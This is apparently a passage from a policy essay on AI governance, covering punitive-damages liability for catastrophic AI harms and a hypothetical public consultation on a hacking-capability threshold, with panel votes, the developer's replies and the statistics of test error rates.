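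The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for the largest harms in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that might come first. If one in 1,000 accidents of some type would become a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages to each small one. Developers would then have good reason to prevent all accidents of that type. But nobody can reliably measure how often such accidents would become catastrophes, and a catastrophe might happen before any smaller accident does.

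Even $10 trillion could not compensate the dead or undo an extinction. People need protections that work before these harms occur, such as a limit on their probability and someone outside the company with the power to stop it.

### A consultation on a hacking threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to train a stronger model next year, and a national regulator requires it to consult people about hacking first. The proposed threshold is that the model breaks into a simulated hospital network, without human help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts. The developer asks people what it must do before anyone outside the company can use a model that reaches this threshold.

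The regulator appoints a panel of 30 people. Associations of hospitals and water companies nominate 12 of them. Eight others maintain software registries or hosting platforms, six own small businesses, and four come from patients' groups. At least ten of the 30 live abroad, and none works for the developer or sells to it. The panel will advise on testing and warnings, while a separate mini-public will consider how much risk society should accept.

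| Day | What happens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer opens the consultation | Ten-page proposal, description of the test, rejected options with reasons, two pages from critics |
| 1–30 | Anyone can comment, and independent advisers teach the panel | Comments from the public |
| 31–45 | The panel questions engineers and critics over four days, then votes | Recommendations, vote counts and minority opinions |
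| 66 | The developer replies | An answer to each recommendation |
| 80 | The regulator decides on any refusals | Decision with reasons |

The regulator announces on the first day how the votes will count. The developer must follow any recommendation that at least 20 members support, unless its chief executive signs a refusal that offers comparable protection and the regulator accepts the refusal. If a recommendation has a majority but fewer than 20 votes, the developer only has to reply with reasons.

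The panel votes 26 to 4 to give hospitals and other defenders the model 30 days before anyone else. It votes 23 to 7 for a contact at the company who answers day and night during tests, and 17 to 13 to ban testing with any internet connection.

In its published reply, the developer agrees to provide the contact. It also accepts the 30 days, unless a rival has already released a model that is equally good at hacking. In that case, the developer will give defenders only ten days, because a longer delay would protect hardly anyone. The chief executive signs this exception, and the regulator accepts it on condition that an outside evaluator compares the two models. The developer refuses the ban because some tests need to download software. Instead, it promises to block all other connections and to look up every domain name in a test beforehand, a check that would have caught the name clash in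 Anthropic's case.

The arrangement is most likely to fail at the test, because defenders get the 30-day head start only if the model crosses the threshold, and a model could fall short by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% and its attempts are independent, it will succeed nine times or fewer out of 20 in 41% of such tests. The developer could then truthfully report that the model had not reached the threshold, and release it without giving defenders any head start.

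The regulator could lower the trigger to seven successes. The test would then miss such a model only 6% of the time, but a weaker model with a true success rate of 30% would set off the trigger in 39% of tests, and its customers would wait a month for little benefit. With 100 attempts and a trigger of 40, both errors would fall to about 2%, though the test would cost more. Panel members can choose between these options without knowing how the model works, as long as the proposal they receive on the first day includes the choice. If the developer sets the number of attempts and the trigger after the vote, it also decides how often hospitals get their 30 days.
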